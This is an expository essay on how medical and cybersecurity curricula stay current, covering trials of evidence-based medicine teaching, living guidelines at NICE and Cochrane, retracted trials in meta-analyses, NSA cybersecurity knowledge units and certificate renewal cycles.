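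Two years later, *A hierarchy of effective teaching and learning to acquire competence* (Khan and Coomarasamy, 2006) turned the finding into a ranking. Interactive teaching in clinical work came first, interactive classroom teaching and lectures given in a clinical setting shared second place, and classroom lectures came last. The paper counts three randomised trials among the same 23 studies instead of four, and only one of the three is on integrated teaching. Its case for interaction draws on a separate review of continuing education for doctors, in which seven of eight studies of interactive workshops found better practice, while six of seven trials of lectures found no significant difference. But the one direct comparison of workshops with lectures in that review found no difference.

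*A cluster randomized controlled trial to evaluate the effectiveness of the clinically integrated RHL evidence-based medicine course* points out that none of the 23 studies had compared standalone and integrated teaching directly either. *The effectiveness of a clinically integrated e-learning course in evidence-based medicine* (Kulier, Coppus and colleagues, 2009) made that comparison with 61 trainees in six British and Dutch obstetrics departments. Half the departments used online modules alongside activities in the clinic, and the others gave lectures from the same slides. On a 62-point knowledge test, the integrated group did better by 3.5 points, but the margin of error ran from 2.7 points worse to 9.8 points better. Self-reported attitudes changed about equally in both groups. The trainees already scored 70% before the course, which left little room to improve, and the trial was too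 small to rule out a useful difference.

Most other comparisons have had similar results. Davis, Chryssafidou and colleagues (2007), in *Computer-based teaching is as good as face to face lecture-based teaching*, randomised 55 newly qualified doctors to computer sessions or a lecture. In a Norwegian trial of 175 students, those who attended five three-hour workshops did no better than those given the same material on a CD. Howard and colleagues reviewed 21 randomised trials, 14 of them with undergraduate medical students, and found no method consistently better than the others. Schools can reasonably choose between formats on cost and teachers' preferences.

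### Measuring what doctors do

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a Dutch trial, *A Clinically Integrated Post-Graduate Training Programme in Evidence-Based Medicine versus 'No Intervention'* (Kok, Hoving and colleagues, 2013). It randomised 54 groups containing 132 doctors who decide whether workers qualify for disability benefit. The trained doctors had five course days over six months, with homework on their own cases and access to a university medical library. The others waited a year for the same course.

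Three months after the course ended, the researchers collected all the reports the doctors wrote in a two-week period. Two assessors, who did not know which group a doctor belonged to, scored each report that claimed to use evidence on six points, such as whether it described a search. Three points was a pass, and 16.7% of the trained doctors' reports passed, compared with 7.0% in the untrained group. That is about one extra evidence-based report for every ten a trained doctor wrote. Many of the cases were routine and probably needed no search, so the share was likely higher among difficult cases.

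The trial has weaknesses. Only 100 of the doctors supplied reports, though the difference was still 6.5 points when the researchers assumed that every missing report would have scored zero. The doctors had volunteered and knew when the reports would be collected. Only the trained group received library access, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the teaching. Still, unlike most of the earlier studies, the trial measured something doctors produced in the course of their work.

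The trained doctors also scored 128 out of 212 on a standard knowledge and skills test, compared with 95 in the untrained group, and most of that gap remained five months later. Their attitudes did not improve, probably because they were already favourable (4.0 out of 5) before the course.

Kok and colleagues knew of three other randomised trials that had measured the behaviour of practising doctors after integrated training. One found that occupational health doctors gave better advice, but it covered a limited number of cases that the doctors chose themselves. The other two, with public health doctors and primary care doctors, found no effect, though the first lost many participants and the second may have been too small. Including their own, two of the four trials had positive results, and the training was more intensive than most medical schools could provide.

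Such results can look better than they are. A smaller trial by Awedew and Abera (2023), *Effectiveness of clinical integrated short course training of evidence based medicine*, randomised 52 trainee specialists in Ethiopia to a four-week online course or a waiting list. The trained group scored 66 on the knowledge test and the waiting-list group 48. But the analysis excluded trainees who had missed too much of the course, which left 44 people. Those who complete a course are often the keenest, so the gap probably overstates what the course would do for everyone.

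### What the overviews add

Bala and colleagues (2021) brought together 22 systematic reviews covering 141 studies. Knowledge improved in all groups of learners, and skills improved more clearly among undergraduates than among qualified staff. Attitudes did not improve consistently, which conflicts with the 2004 finding for integrated teaching. The earlier edition, *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)* (Young, Rohwer and colleagues, 2014), covered 16 reviews and had no evidence about patients. The 2021 edition includes one review that reports better patient outcomes on measures such as infections and length of hospital stay, but none of that review's studies were randomised.

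The 22 reviews contain less evidence than their number suggests, because 60 of the 141 studies appear in more than one of them. Bala and colleagues also rated 17 of the reviews as critically low in quality, including Coomarasamy and Khan's. Common faults were incomplete searches and poor checks for bias in the studies, both of which EBM courses teach students to look for. Bala and colleagues still recommend integrating the teaching into clinical practice, which is sensible, but the evidence for doing so is weaker than its popularity suggests. They also see no need for another review of whether teaching EBM is better than not teaching it.

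Foguem and Manckoundia found 19 studies of undergraduates on clinical placements. Of the 17 that reported numbers, 15 found improvements, but several of these only tested one group before and after a course. In Jordan, for example, the average score of 54 students rose from 27 to 120 on a 200-point test over a two-week course. A gain that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but it does not show what the students remembered a year later. A more informative American study followed 115 students who took a short workshop on searching. Judging by their patient notes and computer logs, the students consulted and cited more evidence afterwards.

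### What students say they can do

Two recent surveys allow a comparison between what students know and what they think they know. *Theoretical Knowledge, Self-Assessed Competence, and Information-Seeking Behaviors in Evidence-Based Medicine* (Kedziora, Glowacka and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a ten-question test given to 329 Polish medical students, some in 2020 and others in 2025. The average score was 4.75. Most students (82%) could define evidence-based medicine (EBM), but only 21% answered correctly on relative risk, the ratio a student needs to work out the number needed to treat for a particular patient. Students who had taken an EBM course averaged 5.12, and the others averaged 4.21. Those who had taken a course may also have been further through their degrees, which could explain part of this small gap.

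Students judged their knowledge of terms fairly well. Those who said they knew more terms tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.67 (a perfect match would be 1). Their ratings of their own ability to appraise a paper predicted their scores much less well, with a correlation of 0.33. The test did not ask them to appraise a paper, so it can't be used to measure how accurately they judged that skill. But 37% said they knew what relative risk was, and many of them were wrong.

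Karmi, Qawasmeh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 709 students in the West Bank in autumn 2025 for *Knowledge, attitudes, and skills towards evidence-based medicine among Palestinian undergraduate medical students*. Of these students, 37% had some EBM training. All the results are self-ratings from students who answered a link in social media groups. On a five-point scale, trained students rated themselves 3.52 for searching databases and 2.89 for appraising clinical research, while untrained students rated themselves 3.18 and 2.47. The number needed to treat was among the less familiar terms. Students felt least able to appraise research, which is the part of EBM that tests cover most often.

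### Too little time to appraise

The main objection is that working doctors do not have time to appraise studies. The junior doctor in the 1992 paper needed half an hour for one question, so four such questions a day would take two hours. Doctors could not keep up by reading in advance either. Howard and colleagues report that Medline adds more than 2,000 citations a day, and reading one day's abstracts at a minute each would take over 33 hours. They warn that many practitioners mistake EBM for keeping up to date in this way, when the method begins with a particular question.

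The studies give some support to the objection. In the Dutch trial, four of the 67 doctors assigned to the course withdrew before it began because they were too busy, and nine doctors across the two groups said they had no time to send in their reports. After five days of teaching, many still found it hard to tell an odds ratio from a relative risk, or to feel confident about an article's quality. Students have the same problem with time, since 56% of those in the Palestinian survey spent less than an hour a week reading medical literature.

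The usual advice is that doctors should rely mainly on pre-appraised sources, chiefly good guidelines and systematic reviews, in which someone has already searched for and judged the underlying studies. Kok and colleagues organised their course this way, covering guidelines and reviews on the second day before individual studies of treatment, prognosis and diagnosis. Kulier and colleagues likewise taught trainees to look for systematic reviews wherever possible.

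This is a good answer for most everyday questions, though the evidence for it is mostly indirect. None of the trials described here compared students who learned to use summaries with students who learned to appraise studies themselves. The closest, a Hong Kong trial with 168 students, compared a pocket card on EBM, a handheld device with searchable medical evidence, and neither. Students reported using evidence most when they had the device, which suggests that easy access matters as well as training. Many students lack that access. In the West Bank, only 18% could use paid databases, and 6% said they used the Cochrane Library, a leading collection of systematic reviews.

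Students who rely on summaries still need to learn appraisal, but what they have to learn about it changes. The stroke guidelines were pre-appraised, yet a doctor who followed them would have put stockings on patients who did not benefit. Students need to be able to check how recent a summary's literature search is, how strong its authors consider the evidence, and whether the studies included patients like the one being treated. Guideline groups can keep the search current by revising their recommendations continuously, but the reader still has to judge the strength of the evidence and whether it applies to the patient. When a disease is new, as COVID-19 was in early 2020, there may be no summary, and students have to appraise the studies themselves, including preprints.

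## Living guidelines: keeping one shared summary up to date

Doctors already had more trials than they could read in 1979, when the epidemiologist Archie Cochrane estimated that 14 were appearing every day. He criticised his profession for having no critical summary of all relevant randomised trials, arranged by specialty and revised periodically. *Shifting Evidence* (Bastian, 2021), a doctoral thesis on the reliability of systematic reviews, recounts what followed. In 1987 Cindy Mulrow checked 50 review articles from four leading medical journals against eight standards of method. None met all eight, and only one met six. In 1992 another team found that systematic reviews of the trials could have given heart attack patients better treatment more than a decade sooner. In 1993 researchers founded the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that writes systematic reviews and tries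 to keep them current.

Besides systematic reviews and guidelines, teachers and clinicians now use point-of-care summaries. These are online references, arranged by clinical problem, that a doctor can consult with the patient in the room. Each summary reflects only the evidence available when its authors last searched.

### How slowly summaries change

Cochrane has gradually relaxed its rule on updating reviews. It first expected authors to update them at least once a year, then decided in 2000 that this was unsustainable and allowed two years. In 2016 it began moving towards updating reviews when needed, and its 2019 handbook set no default interval.

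Bastian followed 177 Cochrane reviews that had been updated in 2003. At first, new versions appeared about every three years. By the end of 2018, 150 were still active, but the median time since their last update was seven years, and 36 had gone more than ten years without one. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Lifecycles of Cochrane Systematic Reviews (2003–2024)* that 64.3% of all 8,477 reviews from that period had never been updated, though some were too recent to need it. Among the updated reviews, the median interval was 57.2 months.

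An old review may still be right. Only five of the 177 updates in 2003 (2.8%) made a major change to a review's conclusions, and Li and colleagues point out that on some topics no important new study appears for years. But Shojania and colleagues found that the first sign that a review needed updating came after a median of 5.5 years, which is less than the seven years that Bastian's reviews had typically gone without an update. A teacher who assigns a review that old should search for newer trials first.

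Publishers of point-of-care summaries sell them partly on being current. Banzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2011), in *Speed of updating online evidence based point of care summaries*, tested this claim on five leading products. They collected 128 systematic reviews published between April and December 2009 that specialist services had flagged as important for practice. Every month until May 2010, two researchers checked whether each product had cited each review. The team then used survival analysis to measure how long each product took to cite a review after its publication.

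Within nine months, DynaMed had cited 87% of the reviews, and none of the others had reached 50%. The median delay was about eight weeks for DynaMed and 42 weeks for EBM Guidelines. UpToDate, eMedicine and Clinical Evidence were too slow for the researchers to calculate a median before the study ended. Yet EBM Guidelines and UpToDate, like DynaMed, described their updating as continuous.

Banzi and colleagues think the difference came mostly from what happened after someone found a new study. A central editorial team updated DynaMed, while Clinical Evidence sent new evidence back to chapter authors and often put the revised text through peer review again. That takes longer but may produce a better summary, and the researchers did not judge whether any of the products had interpreted the new reviews correctly. The figures are more than 15 years old, so they are a poor guide to which product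 is fastest now. It is still useful for teachers to ask how a publisher updates its product, because "continuous" can mean anything from two months to more than a year.

### How NICE ran its living guidelines

During the COVID-19 pandemic, clinical advice had to change in less than a year to be useful. On 20 March 2020, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the public body that writes clinical guidelines for England's health service, published its *Interim process and methods for developing rapid guidelines on COVID-19* and committed to updating the guidelines "as the situation changes". It ran them as living guidelines, meaning that staff watched the evidence continuously and could revise one recommendation without reopening the rest. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024), written by seven NICE staff members,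 describes how this worked.

Every week, the team searched for new studies and considered whether any affected a current recommendation. Every month, it checked whether relevant ongoing trials had published or released data. It also collected what NICE calls "intelligence" from outside enquiries and discussions with committee members, because some reasons for changing advice never appear in a journal.

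The team looked for triggers, meaning new evidence or intelligence that could affect a recommendation. Triggers included a directly relevant study, a substantial change in policy or law, and a drug regulator withdrawing a medicine or issuing a serious safety warning. A change in the disease itself could also be a trigger, if patient data showed a significant shift in hospital admissions or deaths.

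Whenever a trigger arose, the team discussed it using a written framework and decided whether to update the recommendation. Some updates needed a new or revised evidence review, while others only needed an edit, such as a corrected link or clearer wording. NICE could convene a rolling panel of experts when it needed their judgement, and it reused data that other organisations had collected. After publication, the new version was monitored in the same way as the old one.

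Suppose a large trial showed that a recommended drug did not help hospital patients. The weekly search would find the trial, the team would update its analysis of the drug, and the panel would consider rewording the recommendation. Advice on oxygen or on organising a dialysis unit would stay the same. A lecturer could then change one slide, as long as NICE made clear which recommendation had changed and when.

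NICE has since added a method for emergency guidelines to its manual, covering how it will develop, monitor, update and withdraw them. It will consider using the method when the health and care system needs immediate action at national level.

### How long the recommendations lasted

McFarlane and colleagues examined all 26 of NICE's COVID-19 guidelines, from March 2020 to August 2022. They counted each new version of a recommendation separately, for a total of 1,182, and measured how long each lasted before NICE updated or withdrew it. The median was 739 days, about two years, but varied widely by subject.

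| Type of recommendation | Number | A quarter had ended by (days) | Half had ended by (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organising services | 620 | 643 | 739 |
| Diagnosis | 146 | 328 | 368 |
| Patients' experience of care | 110 | 345 | 733 |
| Drug treatment | 205 | 161 | 335 |
| Other treatment, such as breathing support | 80 | 354 | 775 |
| All, including 21 of other types | 1,182 | 332 | 739 |

A lecturer who repeated a talk on COVID-19 drugs a year later would have found that more than half of the recommendations had changed in some way. Advice on other treatments typically lasted more than twice as long as advice on drugs.

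These lifespans do not measure how long the advice stayed correct, because McFarlane and colleagues counted a recommendation as ended even if NICE had only reworded it for clarity, or had reviewed new evidence and kept the same advice. They also counted withdrawals as major updates, and withdrawals were common among the recommendations on organising services, which made up more than half of the total. Lifespans of 739, 775 and 781 days recur in the results, which suggests that NICE withdrew or replaced large batches of its early pandemic advice on the same few days in 2022. If so, the median of 739 days reflects how long the health service needed emergency arrangements more than how quickly the science changed.

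McFarlane and colleagues classed 1,074 of the 1,182 recommendations (91%) as committee consensus, meaning they had no references attached. These lasted a median of 739 days, compared with 321 days for the 60 based on quantitative studies. When nobody is running trials on a question, a weekly search is unlikely to find anything that contradicts the current answer, so teachers shouldn't assume that a long-standing recommendation is well supported.

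An earlier study of NICE's clinical guidelines found a median life of about 60 months, compared with roughly 24 months for the COVID-19 recommendations. But that study followed whole guidelines, which can need revising when only part of them is out of date. Individual NICE recommendations may well last longer than 60 months, which would make the true gap wider. On the other hand, the COVID-19 study defined the end of a recommendation broadly, which would make the gap look wider than it is. COVID-19 was also an unusual subject, because researchers began with no evidence and then published very quickly. The comparison is therefore little help in separating the effect of the living method from the effect of the disease.

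The method more plausibly explains the speed of publication. NICE published its updates an average of 29 days after deciding to make them. In one of the paper's tables, the 29 days instead start at the first trigger, which would mean the process was faster. Withdrawals probably lowered the average, but even recommendations based on quantitative studies took only 38 days. McFarlane and colleagues did not measure whether doctors followed the new advice sooner or patients did better as a result.

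### Who pays, and when to stop

Cochrane also tried continuous updating during the pandemic, with much less success. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) found 25 reviews that described themselves as living. By June 2023, 13 had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four more than once. The researchers compared 16 of the reviews with a list of trials kept for Australia's living COVID-19 guidelines. The reviews had dealt with 118 of the relevant trials but were missing another 119 that looked eligible, and all but one had gaps.

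Cochrane caused some of the delay. Of the 19 versions that authors submitted before October 2021, 18 appeared within three months, but none of the 13 submitted later did. Authors told the researchers that changes to the editorial process had slowed publication, and 49 of the missing trials came out while a review was waiting to be published. Once the sense of emergency faded, authors went back to their normal jobs and found the review work a burden. Some teams lost their funding and continued with money from their own institutions, while others retired their reviews.

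Keeping a living review up to date can take considerable work. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* describes an evaluation of early living reviews in which teams screened between 3 and 300 records a month, and authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours. Li and colleagues expect AI to speed up screening studies and extracting data, but are less sure it will help with fitting new evidence into an existing review and reconsidering the conclusions.

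Some groups never start a living guideline because they lack the funding. An Australian and New Zealand group that wrote a guideline on high blood pressure in pregnancy expected to need updates within two years on questions where the evidence was changing. According to *Developing the Society of Obstetric Medicine Australia and New Zealand (SOMANZ) Hypertension*, the group would have preferred a living guideline but lacked sustained funding for the software, information specialists, methodologists and data analysts required.

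Continuous updating can work when an organisation commits people to it. *Optimizing process and methods for a living systematic review* (Butler, Hartmann-Boyce and colleagues, 2024) reports that Cochrane ran monthly searches for its review of e-cigarettes for quitting smoking, and fully updated the review three times in two years. Australia's Stroke Foundation also updated a large national guideline continuously. The evaluation, *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?*, found the approach feasible and acceptable to developers and users, and recommended reserving it for serious diseases where the evidence changes quickly.

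Checking often but updating only when something has changed takes less work. Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues tried this on 24 reviews commissioned by a US government agency (*Surveillance system assessing the need for updating systematic reviews*), using literature searches, expert opinion and drug safety alerts. Between 11 and 62 months after the reviews' last searches, they judged only two a high priority for updating and 17 a low priority. Six months later they rechecked ten of the reviews, and the priority of only one had changed. Continuously updating all 24 would have been largely wasted effort. For most subjects a scheduled check is probably enough, and a living guideline is worth the extra work where important results are arriving or about to arrive.

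Organisations also need to decide when a living summary should end. Under *Extension of the PRISMA 2020 statement for living systematic reviews (PRISMA-LSR)*, a reporting checklist, authors should state their plan for this. Reasons to stop include conclusive evidence, fading interest in the question, no prospect of new studies, and lack of resources. According to *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, the *BMJ* gives a living review two years, after which editors and authors reassess whether to continue. The protocol for *Respiratory and Cardiovascular Health Effects of e-Cigarette Substitution* included a plan for when the project's grant ended in September 2023. The team would first look for new funding, then for at least two volunteers to keep the reviews going for another year. If both failed, it would publish them as ordinary systematic reviews.

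A survey of 76 living reviews found that 42% of those with a planned schedule had gone more than three times their intended interval without an update, and none carried a notice of retirement. De Silva and colleagues call such reviews "zombie" living reviews. Many of the reviewers they interviewed believed their conclusions were still correct but had no simple way to say so in the Cochrane Library. A zombie review is worse for students than an ordinary old review, because the label "living" gives them a reason not to check the date. By contrast, when NICE withdrew advice it no longer supported, readers could at least tell that it had lapsed.

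### Retracted trials that stay in the summaries

A summary can go out of date when new studies appear or when a journal retracts a trial that the summary already includes, often because the trial's data are unreliable. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2025), known as the VITALITY study, identified 1,330 retracted trials and searched for reviews that had pooled their results. It found 847 such reviews, containing 312 of the trials.

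Xu and colleagues then recalculated 3,902 of the meta-analyses in these reviews without the retracted trials. The direction of the effect reversed in 8.4% of them, so a treatment that had seemed better than its rival, for example, now seemed worse. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, and the size of the effect changed by more than half in 15.7%. Meta-analyses that combined few trials were affected most. These percentages cover only meta-analyses that included at least one retracted trial, so they are not error rates for medical evidence in general.

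A 2006 review of drugs for nausea after surgery shows how much can depend on retracted trials. It pooled 19 trials comparing droperidol with granisetron, and patients on droperidol were 36% more likely to feel sick. Only three of those trials have not been retracted, and they show no clear difference. All eight trials that the review used to compare dizziness on droperidol and on a placebo have been retracted, leaving no evidence on that question. A 2014 guideline that drew on the review called the safety of this group of drugs "well established".

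157 guidelines and similar documents used evidence from 68 reviews whose results had changed substantially. The number of wrong recommendations is probably much smaller, because a guideline may cite a review without using the affected result. The 2014 guideline, for instance, did not use the comparison of nausea on the two drugs.

Thirty-eight percent of the 847 reviews appeared after at least one of their trials had been retracted, so their authors could have found out before publishing. The rest could only have been corrected after publication. The median time from a trial's publication to its retraction was 21 months, long enough for a review to include the trial in good faith.

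Living methods do not automatically solve this, because a weekly search looks for new studies and someone still has to recheck the old ones. McFarlane and colleagues do not include retraction in their examples of triggers, though NICE's definition is broad enough to cover it. Bastian found that guidance on updating reviews also focuses mostly on new studies. She also found that more than 30% of retracted papers in PubMed, the main public index of medical research, and its full-text archive were not labelled as retracted. A teacher who builds a lecture on a meta-analysis of a few small trials should also look up each trial in the Retraction Watch database, and repeat the check before giving the lecture again.

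## Cybersecurity curriculum standards and certificates that expire

A lecturer can teach a retracted trial for years because nobody requires them to check it. Some American colleges, however, have to prove to outsiders that their cybersecurity courses meet a current standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), the US intelligence agency that breaks codes and protects government systems, designates colleges as National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cybersecurity. A college must submit its curriculum to reviewers to earn the title, and again every five years to keep it.

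Joining is voluntary and the title doesn't guarantee funding, but colleges in good standing can apply for the programme's grants and scholarships and advertise the title to applicants and employers. The Austrian medical schools that Baumgartner and colleagues studied have no such incentive, since nobody there rechecks learning objectives after approving them.

### What a college has to show

Under NSA's *NCAE-C 2025 Designation/Re-designation Requirements* (2025), reviewers from the NSA and from colleges already in the programme first validate a particular degree or certificate and then assess the college as a whole.

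The main evidence is a table that matches the degree's compulsory courses (electives don't count) to knowledge units, which are sets of topics and learning outcomes. A bachelor's degree must cover 22 units, made up of three foundational units, five core units and 14 that the college picks from a longer list. The college chooses either a technical core, which includes networking and cryptography, or a non-technical core, which includes law and risk analysis. An associate degree, which usually takes two years, must cover 11 units.

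The college also sends in syllabuses from the last three years, lab instructions from at least three courses, six samples of student work and three anonymised transcripts. It names the three cybersecurity jobs that best fit the degree and writes ten competency statements. Each statement describes a task from one of these jobs, who does it, the resources they use, the standard they must meet and the professional skills they need.

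A new applicant's programme must have run for at least three years and produced one year of graduates. This keeps out degrees that exist only on paper, but it also means a degree in a new subject cannot earn the title in its first three years.

### How the NSA writes a knowledge unit

The NSA and the Department of Homeland Security introduced knowledge units in 2013 to replace older training standards. Their *National Centers of Academic Excellence in Cyber Defense (CD) Knowledge Units* (2013) explains that separate units would make the requirements "easier to update in the future" and let colleges specialise. The recommendations in a living guideline can also be updated separately.

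The NSA's *Cyber Defense (CAE-CD) Knowledge Units (KUs)* (2024) gives each unit a short description, a list of outcomes, a list of topics, vocabulary and the jobs it relates to most closely. One outcome of the unit on cyber threats, for example, is that students can compare attackers' resources, techniques, motives and aversion to risk. The NSA sets no number of teaching hours and doesn't require colleges to test every outcome as written.

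It is less clear how many of the topics a course must cover. The figure in the 2024 document is a majority of them in one place and at least 75% of topics and subtopics in another. A sample form in the 2025 requirements labels topics "recommended and not required". A college preparing an application would be wise to aim for 75%.

### One unit in two editions

The unit on cyber threats appears in both the 2013 and 2024 editions, and most of it survived.

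| Change | Topics |
|---|---|
| Kept | Attackers' motives and techniques; password guessing, malicious software and denial-of-service attacks; social engineering; insiders; covert channels |
| Dropped | Legal issues; web application attacks; MAC spoofing (disguising a device as another on the same network) |
| Added | History of attacks; signs that a system has been broken into; hardware attacks; buffer overflows; ways attackers stay inside a system; organised attack groups; intelligence from public sources |
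| Expanded | Sources of information about threats |

Two of the dropped topics have moved elsewhere. Law has its own core unit, as it did in 2013, and web application security is now an optional unit.

The 2024 unit has 27 topics and subtopics, about 17 of which appear in some form in the 2013 unit. A teacher who had changed nothing since 2013 would therefore cover about 63% of the new unit. Reaching 75% would take 21 topics, so the teacher would need to add four of the ten new ones. Counting merged topics differently would change these figures slightly, but a college can still meet the new edition with a modest revision.

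The expanded entry matters more for keeping a course current. In 2013 its only example of a source was CERT, a name for teams that respond to security emergencies. The 2024 edition also names several public lists of weaknesses and attack methods, including one for attacks on AI systems. Other organisations keep these lists up to date, so a course that uses them can change between editions of the unit.

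The NSA rarely removes anything, and its 2024 cryptography unit still contains every topic from 2013. The examples still include DES, a 1970s encryption standard that modern computers can break by trying every key, and MD5, a hash function that researchers showed to be unsafe in 2004. Both are useful as history, and the 2024 unit has a new heading for cryptographic failures. The unit also adds encryption designed to resist quantum computers, four months after the US standards agency NIST published its first finished standards for it.

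Adding material without removing any makes a course harder to learn from. Crabb, Hundhausen and Gebremedhin (2024) recommend in *A Critical Review of Cybersecurity Education in the United States* that the field draw on educational psychology, particularly cognitive load theory, which holds that people can take in only a little new material at once. The 75% rule helps by letting teachers leave out up to a quarter of each unit.

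The NSA made a bigger change to the set of units as a whole. In 2013 a four-year degree had to cover about 17 compulsory units and at least five optional ones. The total is still 22, but now only eight come from the foundation and core, and the college picks the other 14. A technical degree can therefore skip the unit on cyber threats, which every programme had to cover in 2013. Its students still study threats in a foundational unit, which covers attackers and types of attack more briefly and expects students to be able to discuss current events. Two other units that were compulsory for four-year degrees, basic data analysis and probability and statistics, are no longer on the list.

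### What happens at renewal

The cover of the 2025 requirements gives a start date of January 2026, but the overview and the list of changes give June 2026. A college that renews under them must point out any changes to its degree and confirm that the courses still match the original units. If the courses no longer match, the college must submit another degree that the reviewers have validated.

Colleges can therefore revise courses freely as long as they stay within their chosen units. To swap one unit for another, a college must first get a second degree validated, so that it always has at least one validated degree. A large university might manage this easily, but it would be slow for a community college with a single cybersecurity programme.

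The college must also show that it has a process for improving the degree. In the requirements' worked example, students average 61% on the part of a project that uses Snort, a program that watches network traffic for signs of attack. Their teachers introduce Snort in an earlier course and lecture on it more, and the next class averages around 80%. This is a good way to find out whether students have learned something, but it does not involve asking whether Snort is still worth teaching.

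The NSA and a group of college staff review the requirements every year, but each college has to show that it meets them only every five years. A college that renewed late in 2025, just before the new rules applied, would have its next full review in late 2030, almost six years after the NSA published the 2024 units. Between reviews, the college files an annual report with student numbers and similar figures, due on 30 January. If the report is more than 30 days late, the NSA puts the college on probation, and after 90 days it takes the college off the public list. After 180 days, the college can be suspended and have to reapply.

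### Three other standards

The NICE framework, which NIST maintains, lists cybersecurity jobs with the tasks, knowledge and skills that go with each. Employers use it to describe positions. Colleges in the NSA programme choose their three jobs from it or from a similar list kept by the Department of Defense.

NIST used to revise the NICE Framework rarely. It describes version 1.0.0 of the framework's components, from March 2024, as the first official version since 2017, and says it now plans major and minor updates as software companies do. According to NIST's list of updates, version 2.0.0 followed in March 2025 and version 2.1.0 that December. NIST's *NICE Framework Change Logs* date version 2.2.0 to 28 April 2026.

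These releases vary a great deal in substance. In version 2.0.0, NIST added 111 statements about tasks, knowledge and skills and removed 275, according to NICCS, the US government's website on cybersecurity careers. Many of the removed statements were duplicates, so the totals overstate how fast the framework changes. The section on AI security is a better measure. It began in March 2024 as a title and a short description. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026) explains that NIST would add the knowledge and skills for such sections later. NIST proposed an update in June 2025 and released it that December, according to its *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025). A college that waited for the finished version would have waited 21 months.

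CSEC2017 is a set of guidelines for whole degrees, written by computing societies including the Association for Computing Machinery and published in 2017. It divides cybersecurity into eight areas, from data security to the security of societies. A companion for two-year colleges came out in 2020. *Cyber 1 & 2* (Huff, Dai and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer supplement. An eight-person task force was asked to revise what introductory college courses and advanced high-school courses should cover, but not the more advanced parts of the 2017 guidelines. It consulted focus groups, then released a full draft with a survey. The supplement consists mainly of learning outcomes, and it keeps the eight areas and adds topics that cut across them. Three universities already use it for a two-semester introductory sequence.

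The Cyber Security Body of Knowledge (CyBOK) is a British project, led from the University of Bristol, to write down the established knowledge of the field. Each chapter is a reference text written by specialists and doesn't include a course outline. Version 1.0 appeared in 2019, and version 1.1 added two chapters in 2021. The editors can revise one chapter at a time. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre uses CyBOK when it certifies degrees, so CyBOK influences degrees there much as the NSA's units do in the United States.

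| Standard | Contents | Versions | Update cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA knowledge units | Topics and outcomes for a degree | 2013 and 2024, among others | Yearly review of the requirements; renewal every five years for colleges |
| NICE framework | Jobs, tasks, knowledge and skills | 2017, 2024, two in 2025, 2026 | Major and minor releases when ready |
| CSEC2017 | Guidelines for degrees | 2017; supplement in 2025 | None fixed |
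| CyBOK | Reference chapters | 2019, 2021 | None fixed; single chapters can change |

Teachers can use NICE to find new jobs and skills, which will probably show up there first, and CyBOK to study the underlying ideas, which it explains at much greater length.

### New units on AI in under five months

The NSA and the National Science Foundation can also move quickly. *CyberAI*, by Kaza, Taylor and colleagues, describes how twelve experts from nine colleges wrote units for two new kinds of programme in less than five months, from first draft to release. SecureAI teaches students to protect AI systems, and AICyber teaches them to use AI to defend other systems. The experts went through six early versions and used AI assistants to help word the descriptions and learning outcomes. More than 200 people contributed.

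They saved time by reusing existing material. Five of the 20 units in the two programmes have the same names as units that cybersecurity colleges already taught, such as basic networking. SecureAI students also study machine learning, adversarial learning (how attackers fool or corrupt a model) and security throughout an AI system's life. Mathematics is now a foundational unit in both programmes, although the general cybersecurity list no longer includes probability and statistics.

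Sixteen colleges piloted the validation process between March and June 2025, 12 for AICyber and four for SecureAI. Only colleges that already held an NSA title could apply. Kaza and colleagues report that feedback from the pilot led to final changes in the units. They expected the first programmes to receive recognition by October 2025. The pilot tested whether colleges could meet the requirements, but not whether students learned more as a result, and the account comes from the people who ran the project.

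The experts could move this fast because they were writing for volunteers who wanted the units. Nobody had to rewrite an existing degree or give up teaching hours, the requirements that slow down the Austrian medical schools. A college that adopts the units still has to find staff who know both fields, and Kaza and colleagues say there are few.

### Keeping a library of teaching materials relevant

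Teachers at colleges without such staff need ready-made courses. CLARK, a free online library run from Towson University in Maryland, has cybersecurity teaching materials ranging from short exercises to 15-week courses.

An NSA-funded task force started by cataloguing existing course materials. It had counted 1,098 sets on 25 topics by 2024, according to slides on the CAE Community (2024) website, and more than 1,300 sets a year later (Tang, West and colleagues, 2025, *Cybersecurity Curriculum Task Force 2.0*). It then used industry focus groups and a survey to find out what was missing, and the answers included ransomware, self-driving vehicles and the security of software suppliers. The task force gave colleges more than $600,000 to write new materials, mostly within a year, with a check halfway through and technical and editorial reviews at the end.

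Older materials also need checking. In relevancy reviews, CLARK's editors check whether a resource still fits current standards, uses real problems, works in a classroom and is likely to stay relevant as threats change quickly. They had reviewed more than 240 resources by 3 April 2023, according to slides from the CAE Community. That was between a fifth and a quarter of the library, if the task force's 2024 catalogue is a fair guide to its size. No later total is available, so it is unclear whether the reviews have kept up with the growing collection.

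Updating a resource takes more work than reviewing it. Towson University's *Cybersecurity Curriculum Task Force 2.0* features three recently updated resources, including a full course on reverse engineering, and a longer list of new ones. Tang and colleagues mention small grants for updating existing materials, which are a sensible use of money because authors usually get more credit for a new course than for updating an old one.

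### Certificates with an expiry date

Professional certificates address the same problem for people who have left college. CompTIA's Security+ is a common first certificate in cybersecurity, and ISC2's CISSP is for people with several years of experience. Both last three years.

Each certificate is kept current in two ways. The first is the exam outline, a published list of what candidates must know, which the issuing organisation revises about every three years. ISC2 does this by surveying certificate holders about the work they do. It revised the CISSP outline in 2021 and again in April 2024, when it changed the weights of only two of the eight subject areas, by one percentage point each. CompTIA introduced a new version of Security+ in November 2023 and withdrew the old one in July 2024. A college that prepares students for Security+ therefore had about nine months to update its course,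 much less than the five years between NSA renewals. If it hadn't, its students would have paid to prepare for an exam they could no longer take.

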